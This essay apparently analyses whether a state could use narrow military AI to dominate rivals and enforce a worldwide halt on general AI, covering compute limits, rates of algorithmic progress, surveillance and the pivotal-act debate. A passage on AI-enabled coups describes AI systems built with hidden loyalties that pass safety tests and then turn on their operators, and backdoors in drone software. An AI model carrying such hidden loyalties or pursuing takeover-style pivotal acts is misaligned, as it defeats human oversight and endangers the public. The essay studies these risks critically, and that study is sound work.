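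A third reader thought the result also depended on attitudes to risk. A government would probably decline a gamble with a 50 percent chance of ruling the world and a 50 percent chance of destruction, while an AI that cared only about the size of the prize might accept it. Narrow military AI leaves the decision to people, who have something to lose. This makes the leader less likely to start a reckless war, but also less likely to carry out the plan.

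Historians can explain American restraint in several ways. The country had too few bombs and bombers, Truman hated the weapon, many Americans rejected the idea of striking first, and the government thought it had several more years. The shortage of weapons might not apply to a leader with a well-equipped AI arsenal, but the other reasons could apply to any democracy that had to decide quickly whether to attack a country that had not attacked it.

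### How would the leader know that it had won?

Turchin uses the atomic monopoly to illustrate what he calls the knowability of a decisive advantage. A country may be strong enough to win without realising it, because the outcome also depends on its rivals' capabilities, which they have good reason to be vague about. In 1947, Soviet officials claimed that the bomb was no longer a secret, though their first test was almost two years away. When they did have a bomb in 1949, they said nothing, so the United States could not learn much from either their claim or their silence.

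This is why Turchin thinks informational dominance has to come first. If a leader overestimates its lead and attacks, it may start a world war. If it cannot tell whether it is ahead, both it and its rivals may do nothing.

He believes narrow AI could make a decisive advantage unusually easy to recognise, because the systems that gave the leader its advantage would also reveal its rivals' secrets. His main example is Enigma, where the wartime record shows that the British misjudged their own lead for more than a year.

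A little probability shows how good the leader's intelligence would have to be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a leader in this position really can disarm its rival. Its intelligence service correctly recognises a decisive advantage 90 percent of the time, but also reports one in 10 percent of the cases where there is none. If the service reports a decisive advantage, the probability that it exists is:

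(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent

Real decisive advantages are so rare that false alarms are as common as correct reports. Suppose the leader values its present position at 80, domination at 100 and a failed attack at 0. It should then attack only if it is more than 80 percent sure of success, and to be that sure it would need an intelligence service that raised a false alarm at most 2.5 percent of the time.

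Intelligence services have badly underestimated and badly overestimated other countries' weapons programmes. American analysts underestimated the Soviet nuclear programme in 1949. In 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. They made the second mistake even though the United States had overwhelming military superiority and information from years of earlier inspections.

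Better AI would help with only part of this problem. It could search far more messages and pictures than people can. But in 1947 the analysts already had the report about the calcium and dismissed it because they were confident in their geology. A program might have given the report more weight, or it might have relied on the same surveys and reached the same conclusion.

### How long would the lead last?

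Turchin's guess that the lead would last no more than a year isn't based on data, but we can compare it with how quickly AI developers catch up with each other today.

Epoch AI and AISI have both measured how far other models trail the best ones. Estimates of China's lag behind the United States vary more. They include one from an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an Epoch AI average since 2023, and one from *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario. The table compares these lags with the time the American military takes to put new technology into use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government, has figures on this for major weapons.

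| Quantity | Time |
|---|---|
| Turchin's guess for a decisive advantage from narrow AI | At most 12 months |
| Lag of open models in 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 4 months |
| Lag on cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| China's lag behind the United States (The Cipher Brief) | 2 to 3 months |
| China's average lag since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| China's lag until early 2027 (*AI 2027*) | About 6 months |
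| Certifying a model for the American military (The Cipher Brief) | Sometimes more than a year |
| Delivering the first version of a major American weapon (GAO, 2025) | Almost 12 years on average |

All of the measured lags are shorter than Turchin's year. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, a lead of 4 to 7 months means the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. That advantage is useful, but it's hard to see how it would let one great power disarm another.

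These figures describe general-purpose models that outsiders can test. A secret military system might stay ahead for much longer. In 1974, for instance, the designers of an American encryption standard and the National Security Agency already knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful codebreaking method that academics did not publish until around 1990. However, the agency then employed many of the world's best cryptographers, whereas much of today's leading AI research takes place in companies.

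The time needed to field a system can shorten a lead or lengthen it, because the rival has to field its own system as well. The leader's advantage in actual weapons lasts for:

lead in the technology + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs a year to put a new model into service. It will have the better weapons for only two months if its rival needs eight months to do the same, but for eighteen months if the rival needs two years. The Cipher Brief piece suggests that China may put models into service faster than the United States, because its reviews of AI models before their public release can speed up deployment.

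Software for existing equipment can spread much faster than new equipment. Drone units in Ukraine change their software within weeks, so a better program for recognising launchers could quickly reach the ground stations of existing satellites. A network of underwater sensors could take many years to install. The advantages a leader can field within a year are therefore mostly ones a rival can also copy or counter in that time.

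The leader also has to spend part of the time it is ahead deciding whether to use its advantage. The American government took three years to settle who could order the use of an atomic bomb. A president who received a secret report that the United States could disarm China at any time in the next ten months would have to check the report, consult advisers and prepare an attack, all without alerting China.

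### What if the lead is large but not decisive?

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is often not enough to win. The United States fought in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to change or protect a government, and the paper counts all three wars as failures, even though the United States was far stronger than its opponents by every measure. The United States has a much smaller advantage over China than it had over any of those countries.

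Mateusz gives the more extreme example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have only Stone Age technology and violently resist contact. Modern states could easily kill them all, but could not make them join the modern world in a morally acceptable way. He admits that other factors matter too, including how little anyone would gain from controlling the island.

In Iraq, the American army defeated the government in about three weeks and failed mainly at building a new one. The comparison with past wars is therefore imperfect, because a leader that only wanted to stop AI research would not have to govern its rivals or change their culture. But it would still need access to their laboratories for many years, which would require the kind of local cooperation that the United States struggled to get in Afghanistan and Iraq.

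Mateusz also considers what the United States could do with a lead that would win it a war against China, but only with heavy losses. He finds that most people who want the United States to race for such a lead don't say how it would use one. One exception is Amodei, whose coalition of democracies would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition. It would gradually isolate its adversaries until they preferred to accept the same offer. Mateusz objects that this works only if China cannot catch up, and DeepSeek's success suggests it can.

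Mateusz doubts that the United States would attack to preserve its lead. It did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, when each was building a nuclear force. A large cyberattack might also be difficult, since Stuxnet took years of preparation, much of it spent gathering intelligence and arranging access to the target. He thinks that work will be harder to automate with AI than programming. China would also defend its AI projects better than Iran defended its centrifuges.

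If the leader won't use force, its rivals may discover that they can refuse its demands. It would have spent money on the race and alarmed everyone else without getting them to stop developing general AI. The leader could still use its lead in ordinary diplomacy to persuade a rival to accept a compromise, such as inspections on both sides. But it would have to negotiate before the rival caught up, so the rival would have a reason to stall.

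A leader about to lose its advantage may also look for a new one. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, within five months of the first Soviet atomic test. General AI would be the obvious equivalent for a country losing its lead in narrow AI.

### Who would actually have the advantage?

Power within the leading country may be divided, though this section has so far treated the leader as a single decision-maker. It was divided even during the atomic monopoly, when civilians kept the bombs, the military had the aircraft and planned how to use the bombs, and only the president could give the military the bombs. With AI, a company may have the strongest systems. OpenAI and Anthropic knew what their best hacking models could do before most of the US government did, and each decided who could use them.

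A company with a powerful cyberweapon would lack most of what Turchin thinks a leader needs, including nuclear weapons, spies and an army. It could offer its systems to the state, withhold them, or work with one part of the government against another. An intelligence agency might have more of the necessary resources, but its leaders could hide the advantage from elected politicians, who then could not decide whether to use it.

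The advantage could also help a small group seize power in its own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- **Loyal replacements.** A head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Coups have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and the attempt in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament building. Machines might not refuse.
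- **Secret loyalties.** Someone who leads an AI project builds in a hidden loyalty to themselves. Military robots could pass every safety test and then turn on the government after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government are the only ones who can use AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and they use it to gain power until they can take over.

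Davidson and his co-authors focus mainly on AI that is more broadly capable than people. Narrow AI could not replace a whole civil service or plan a complicated takeover alone. But a swarm of armed drones can follow one commander's orders without general intelligence, and a programmer could hide a backdoor in its software. Dominating one's own country is also easier than dominating the world, because it doesn't require disarming another nuclear power.

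Turchin also worries about corrupt governments, which he calls mafia states. Officials who mainly want to stay in power and enrich themselves plan for the near term, and they may take large risks if others would suffer the consequences. Such a government might recognise its advantage but use it against domestic opponents rather than to prevent general AI.

To prevent coups, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These precautions would make it harder for a few people to misuse an advantage, but they conflict with the secrecy that Turchin's plan requires. Each additional company, agency or committee that knows what the systems can do gives a rival's spies another way to find out.

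## Would the winner stop developing AI, and could it make everyone else stop?

A leader that has disarmed its rivals no longer has to race them, which removes its most urgent reason to develop AI, but it may have other reasons to continue. It also has to stop the rest of the world from building general AI until someone knows how to control it. This becomes harder every year because the amount of computing power needed to build general AI keeps falling.

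### Reasons to stop

The end of the Cold War is an encouraging precedent. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, less than a year after the Soviet Union broke up. Better bombs were worth much less without a rival. But nuclear tests had no commercial or medical benefits, so they were unusually easy to give up.

A winner may also fear for its own position. An uncontrolled general AI would threaten a dictator as much as anyone else. Even a controlled one would give enormous power to the people who ran it, such as a laboratory director or an ambitious general. A government that had just gained dominance through military AI would understand this risk better than most, and might outlaw general AI for the same reason governments outlaw private armies.

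This motive may be more dependable than concern for humanity. Turchin expects national or sectarian aims to drive most takeovers, and a party with such aims would still want to stay in power. But a ruler who fears other people's AI may feel safe with a laboratory he trusts, and would then ban general AI for everyone but himself.

### Reasons to carry on

Most of the pressure to develop AI comes from inside a country, and a victory abroad would not remove it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and several of its reasons would apply to a winner. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect great personal rewards from it. They already lobby against regulation, and might use their own AI systems to sway the public.

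The medical argument for continuing may be the hardest to resist. Even if a government warns voters that general AI is dangerous, a company can tell them that it would cure their children. Goertzel anticipated this by giving his AI Nanny a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. A stop that allowed narrow AI such as AlphaFold could keep some of these benefits, but the public would still have to accept that some cures might come later or never.

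An imperfect ban might also lead the winner to start again, for fear that someone else had never stopped. As an example with invented figures, suppose the winner believes that hidden projects have a 2 percent chance each year of producing an uncontrolled general AI, and that it would have a 30 percent chance of losing control if it built one itself now. The total risk from hidden projects reaches 30 percent after about 18 years. If the winner expected to need longer than that to make general AI safe, it would conclude that it should build one now.

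Finally, the winner's own companies and agencies would keep competing with each other, with companies seeking better products and intelligence agencies seeking larger budgets. The government might find it hard to inspect them because it would owe them for helping to win the war. The agency that enforced the ban would have the strongest excuse for developing more capable AI.

A partial stop, in which the winner restrains others but not itself, therefore seems much more likely than a complete one. It would remove foreign competition, but the winner's own laboratories could still produce an uncontrolled AI.

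### What would the winner have to watch?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has published detailed proposals for halting AI by agreement. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, so they accept sacrifices that other people would reject. In one proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. A winner that imposed a stop by force would have to monitor much the same things as this coalition.

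Enforcement would start with chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find, so inspectors would check sales records, electricity use and satellite pictures, and rely on tips from employees. Under the plan, nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

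Inspectors would also need to know what each data centre was calculating, because the plan lets people keep using existing models. It bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and may use only methods on an official list. The limit for further training of older models is 10²³. These rules are strict by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train.

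Better methods can produce the same model with fewer chips, so watching computers isn't enough. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general models more capable or helps people evade inspection. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview them, and informants could report secret projects. The plan makes exceptions for safe narrow AI, such as self-driving cars.

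The exceptions would suit a winner that depended on narrow military AI, because it could keep improving its drones and image recognition. It would also need those tools to enforce the ban.

### Goertzel's Nanny and Turchin's AI Police

Goertzel would leave enforcement to the Nanny, which would block any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its goals. Critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a project that might lead to something more intelligent than itself. Goertzel compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees.

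That answer works only if the Nanny is far more intelligent than the people it supervises, and Turchin's AI Police would not be. He says it would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. It would identify every research centre capable of dangerous work and install monitoring tools there. It would also look for early signs of danger. His model was Palantir software with which police in New Orleans used people's social connections to identify likely criminals, so that officers could watch them more closely.

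A police force can learn to predict burglary from thousands of past burglaries, but nobody has ever built an uncontrolled general AI, so software meant to prevent one would have no examples to learn from. It might be good at noticing that a known researcher had disappeared or that a warehouse was using too much electricity, and much worse at recognising a new idea.

Turchin also warns that nobody would be watching the people who run the surveillance. He suggests making everyone transparent to everyone else instead of giving one agency all the information. That might protect the public, but it is hard to reconcile with a state that won by keeping secrets.

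Whether the winner could make everyone else stop also depends on the kind of AI that brought victory. An intelligence system that had exposed a rival's secrets could then look for illegal laboratories, but a program that had found a way to win a nuclear war would be useless for that, and Turchin says the winner would quickly have to invent something else.

### Imposed or agreed?

A dominant state could enforce some measures that an agreement probably could not. Barnett expects governments to resist inspections of military data centres, and thinks they might hoard chips before a ban begins. A country that has lost its deterrent may have to let inspectors in. The winner could also dismantle foreign chip factories and data centres. Scher and colleagues chose a gentler plan, but they note that after such dismantling, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to break the ban.

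On the other hand, enforcement depends on the cooperation of local people. A Chinese engineer concerned for everyone's safety might report a secret laboratory to a body that China had helped to set up, but would probably be less willing to report it to an occupying power. Researchers who thought of the ban as foreign rule might see breaking it as resistance.

Under the MIRI plan, the United States and China also check each other, since each can run its own inspections and veto changes to the rules. Barnett points out that the Cold War superpowers accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. Under a stop imposed by the winner, nobody would inspect the winner, so the laboratories most capable of building general AI would be the only ones without outside supervision.

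In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare an agreed halt with an American national project that races to establish control over the world's AI. They rate the risks of war and of losing control as low under the halt and high under the project. They rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium under the halt and high under the project. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and the project they describe builds very advanced AI. A winner that had relied only on narrow AI would face less risk of losing control than they suggest, but the risks of war and of a bad regime would remain.

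The obvious weakness of an agreement is that no government has accepted one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with information exchanges and building up to the full halt in stages.

Stopping AI development, or making others stop, becomes much harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest open models are about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem, because copies exist on many chips throughout training and the developer can easily keep one.

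The MIRI plan avoids this by stopping before such a model exists. A winner in this scenario might be too late to do that. If it had won with a general-purpose model that could disable another state's defences, its own weapon would be the dangerous model. Barnett would also count a model as dangerous if it could do much of the work of building a more dangerous one. The winner would then have to guard every copy of its model for as long as the stop lasted, and its former enemies would have strong reasons to steal one.

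### Why the limit has to keep falling

A stop that relies on counting chips gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose that training a general AI would take 5×10²⁶ FLOP today, and that better methods cut this by a factor of three every year. After five years, the same training would take 5×10²⁶ / 3⁵, or about 2×10²⁴ FLOP. After ten years it would take about 8×10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which the MIRI plan requires any approval. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would take about 6×10²² FLOP after five years.

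Threefold is the most widely used estimate. It comes from a 2024 paper on models released up to 2023. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The term k measures how much capability improves with additional compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

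The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from three families of four models each. One family gives a fourfold improvement a year and another gives twentyfold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate at the high end. It tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given score between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 per year, depending on how the results are averaged. The author expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 in the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 per year.

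*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements in small experiments, and its results fall at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI estimates that they imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for models trained with 10²³ FLOP.

The table applies these rates to the example. The last column shows when someone could train the model within a year on the largest cluster the MIRI plan leaves unmonitored. That cluster has 16 chips, which can perform about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year if they run at 40 percent of their rated speed.

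| Yearly gain | Source | Range given | FLOP after 5 years | FLOP after 10 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | None | 9×10²⁴ | 2×10²³ | 10 |
| 3× | The 2024 paper | 1.5× to 64× | 2×10²⁴ | 8×10²¹ | 7 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1× to 50× | 6×10²² | 8×10¹⁸ | 4 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2× to 50× | 5×10²¹ | 5×10¹⁶ | 3 |
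| 20× | MIRI | 2× to 200× | 2×10²⁰ | 5×10¹³ | 3 |

The highest rates cannot last for ten years. A phone can do 5×10¹³ calculations in about a minute, and it is hard to believe that anyone could train a general AI with so few. Training must require some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how much. The table is more reliable for the first few years, and even at threefold a year, the unmonitored cluster becomes large enough in seven years.

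Cheaper hardware makes enforcement harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power one dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. Together with a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of methods, this cuts the cost of a given model by a factor of almost four each year, or a factor of about 900 over five years. People could also link several permitted clusters over the internet, and Barnett notes that AI companies are still publishing research on how to do this efficiently.

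The winner could respond by lowering its limits. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain, it would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years, and monitor every chip after three.

### How far would a research ban slow this?

Nobody seems to have estimated how much a ban on AI research would slow the trend, but the slowdown needed can be calculated. If the model in the example must stay above a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, methods can improve by a factor of 500 before the limit fails. A ten-year stop therefore allows improvement of 86 percent a year, a 20-year stop 36 percent, and a 50-year stop only 13 percent. Goertzel's Nanny was supposed to rule for up to 200 years, which would allow 3 percent a year.

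A threefold gain each year is an improvement of 200 percent, but a 50-year stop could allow only 13 percent a year, so it would have to prevent almost all progress. Setting the limit a hundred times lower would raise that allowance to only 24 percent.

Some evidence suggests that a ban could have a large effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

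If this pattern holds, part of what looks like steady invention comes from building bigger models. A cap on training would then slow progress even if researchers kept working, and a secret laboratory with a few chips would gain less from each discovery. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them to models trained with at least 100,000 times as much compute.

The concentration of progress in a few ideas also hurts the winner, because its police would have to stop rare breakthroughs, which are much harder to foresee than routine engineering. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone produced a 7.2-fold gain, or almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A few people with a similar idea could suddenly undo several years of a 50-year plan.

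Better training data explains much of the remaining progress, and such data may be hard to police because existing models can produce it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, keeping 97 percent of its abilities while taking 3 percent as much compute to train. Copying in this way spreads existing abilities but doesn't by itself create a model better than the original. A winner would therefore have a strong reason to stop before anyone has built general AI, because afterwards every copy could be used to train others with less compute.

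A ban on human researchers would also achieve little once AI could do their work. Barnett thinks governments should therefore stop before that point, which may leave them less time than the training limits suggest. He considers improvements in methods almost impossible to reverse. Even a state that seized chips couldn't make thousands of people forget the methods they had read about.

### The record of nuclear non-proliferation

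Nuclear weapons are the longest-running test of whether dominant powers can hold back a technology. After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually backed a less ambitious agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Under the treaty, five countries kept their weapons, and the other parties promised not to build any and to accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

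Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. American pressure helped end secret weapons programmes in Taiwan and South Korea, both of which relied on the United States for protection. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have also failed several times. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built them since 1970, which is one new nuclear state about every 14 years. Israel probably had them already. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and they learned how large it was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Even a superpower often has more urgent goals than preventing proliferation. The United States largely tolerated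 Pakistan's programme during the 1980s because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

The world has survived gaining one new nuclear state every 14 years because the others can deter it. Scher and colleagues argue that a stop on superintelligence can't fail even once, so they ask countries to help prevent violations anywhere in the world. By that standard, a stop that failed as often as efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons would be inadequate.

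AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which nobody can copy or email, and the amount needed has not changed much since 1945. The gas centrifuge did make enrichment more efficient, much as better training methods do for AI, using about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older method needed. Pakistan built its bomb with centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands, and Iran later used related ones at Natanz. But that change took decades, while AI training, with efficiency tripling each year, becomes 50 times as efficient in about three and a half years.

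The treaty did less to restrain the powers that led it. It obliged the nuclear states to negotiate towards disarmament, but the world's stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. The two superpowers still feared each other, whereas the winner in this scenario would have no such rival. Even so, all five recognised nuclear states still have the bomb more than fifty years later, and they have put far more effort into stopping other countries from getting it than into disarming.

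A more hopeful precedent is the ban on lasers designed to blind people, which countries agreed to in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Scher and colleagues cite it as a case of preventing a weapon instead of containing it. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, and the rewards for building general AI are much greater.

### Policing everyone

As long as general AI takes thousands of chips, enforcing a stop is mainly a matter of regulating an industry, but once a home computer is enough, it would mean monitoring ordinary computers. A good gaming computer has roughly a hundredth of the power of the 16-chip cluster. In the example, it could train the model in a year after about eleven years of threefold annual gains, or seven years of sixfold gains. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and say doing so would certainly be wrong. This is their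 main reason for restricting research.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a government would have to do at that stage. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if people could make atomic bombs at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use them, and punishing them afterwards would be pointless.

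He argues that such a world could survive only with effective global governance and preventive policing, both of which it now lacks. Preventive policing means watching everyone closely enough to stop almost any individual before they act. To show how far this might go, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software screens the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. Narrow AI would make such a system feasible, since no state could employ enough people to watch everybody.

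Bostrom does not claim that the world is certainly like this, and he warns that governments could abuse such a system. He argues only that if a black ball exists and people can't avoid drawing it, the alternative to surveillance is disaster. General AI that anyone could build at home and nobody could control would be a clear case. The winner would therefore have to go beyond its first restrictions on data centres and monitor more of private life the longer the stop lasted.

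The winner might keep the power to make others stop even after it is no longer needed. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin describes a government that sets up a temporary surveillance state to prevent an AI takeover and never removes it. He judges lasting global totalitarianism to be severe but not very plausible, partly because totalitarian states are rare, though he bases these ratings on intuition. He also points out that some remedies conflict, since a government can later use surveillance meant to stop terrorists against its critics.

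*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines how long such a regime could last. He observed that popular revolts have rarely brought down totalitarian states. These states usually softened when a leader died and less committed successors took over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. The other great danger to them was the example of freer and richer countries. A world government would remove that danger because its subjects would have no other country to compare it with. Caplan's personal guess was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand.

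The dominant state might be a democracy that imposed a stop and left most other matters alone. But it would need a permanent secret police with access to every computer, and the governments it had defeated could no longer restrain it from outside. Scher and colleagues address similar worries about their own plan. They reply that superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology, which would be worse. They also propose transparency, control by several countries and limits on the inspectors' authority. A state that had imposed the stop alone could adopt the transparency and the limits, but it could also abolish them.

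Even with narrow AI, such a regime would still face the problem of succession, and its officials would still grow old, quarrel and take bribes. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that general AI could change this. An institution could write its goals into AI systems, keep many copies to detect and correct any drift, and leave enforcement to machines instead of ageing officials. They think it could then preserve itself for millions of years or longer.

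If the winner stopped all development of general AI, it would not have the technology itself, so its rule would probably be no more permanent than that of earlier empires. This is reassuring for everyone else, but it also gives the regime a reason to break its own ban. A government that feared losing power when its founder died could build general AI to keep control, in laboratories nobody else was allowed to inspect.

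## Does dominance by one actor raise or lower the chance of uncontrolled general AI?

A dominant actor that secretly breaks its own ban does not improve safety. But another might keep the ban, and a world with no dominant actor is also dangerous. People who disagree about whether dominance reduces the danger are often thinking about different stages. Those who expect it to help mostly consider what a single power could do once in charge, while their critics worry more about the years before that and about failed attempts to gain dominance.

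### What a single power could do

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the general argument for a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton has no rival to race against, so it avoids the first coordination problem Bostrom lists, a dangerous arms race.

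An AI developer without rivals would be more cautious and have more time. It could stop for a year whenever a model did something strange, whereas a close rival would tempt it to skip tests, as in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

Bostrom says a singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose inhabitants pursue very different goals. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into nation states and alliances.

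However, Bostrom's argument supports this scenario less than it seems to. He wants a singleton partly to prevent a single state from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else. He also warns that creating a singleton by force could bring losses and risks if its opponents are still powerful. Someone could therefore accept his whole case for singletons and still oppose any country's attempt to become one.

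Narrow AI removes one weakness of the usual case for dominance, which is the assumption that a country could control its superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this case the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence could easily neutralise its opponents and forcibly stop all other AI programmes. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to advance about as quickly but think people would lose control of it. A leader with narrow AI could accept both doctrines' warnings and try to win without building superintelligence, but narrow AI might not be strong enough for that.

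### The pivotal act

Much of the debate about using AI to stop AI concerns a "pivotal act", a single act that changes the world enough that it is no longer headed for disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, often uses the example of an AI that burns every graphics processor in the world. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that this would stop the next laboratory from destroying the world six months later, while milder measures, such as using a language model to improve public debate on Twitter, would not.

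Yudkowsky also argues that there are no "weak" pivotal acts, which an AI could carry out while still too limited to be dangerous but which people could not already carry out without it. He says that preventing everyone else from building general AI takes a great deal of power, and that an AI with that much power is not safe just because it is limited.

If he is right, Turchin's plan fails, because it amounts to a weak pivotal act by a state. The plan's best defence is that the AI does not have to supply most of the power. The United States could already destroy the few factories that make the most advanced chips, most of which are in Taiwan, but doing so would risk war with a nuclear power. Narrow AI would only have to remove the threat of retaliation, but that seems to be what it is least able to do against Russia or a well-prepared China.

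### Critch's objection

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) criticised plans in which an AI company uses general AI to shut down all other AI companies. The company might hack its competitors, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, turn the public against them or threaten them. Critch thinks such a plan does harm years before anyone carries it out. Outsiders will not want to work with people who are preparing to attack them. As the team planning it grows, its members will suspect each other of disloyalty. If they get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors will hear about the plan from people who change jobs. They will then fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to build general AI first.

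Critch also argues that the danger of general AI does not imply that the first company has to stop other projects itself. He agrees that general AI could kill everyone and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one will probably build an unsafe system. But before the first company has general AI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can show these to influential people who had not believed in the danger, and they can then help to regulate the technology.

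He thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. But he does not want AI developers to be the ones planning this.

Some of these objections are weaker against a state. Governments already employ soldiers and spies, and people expect them to use force in an emergency. But frightening competitors is more dangerous when they are nuclear powers, which can go to war, than when they are companies, which can only work faster. The pressure to act quickly would also be greater if the advantage lasted no more than a year, as Turchin expects.

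The forum post *Claim* uses a simple game with two equally capable players to suggest that credible plans for a pivotal act encourage racing. Its author admits not having checked the results carefully, so the post adds little to Critch's argument.

### If not one actor, then who?

In the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, one reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The reader said people support pivotal acts because they doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations or other institutions to act in time, not because they have made a logical mistake.

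Critch answered this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) by proposing that many states and companies each contribute part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists and agrees with it, but draws the opposite conclusion, that no single actor should attempt something so dangerous. He argues that an attempt by many actors would be safer and more practical, though he doesn't promise it would succeed.

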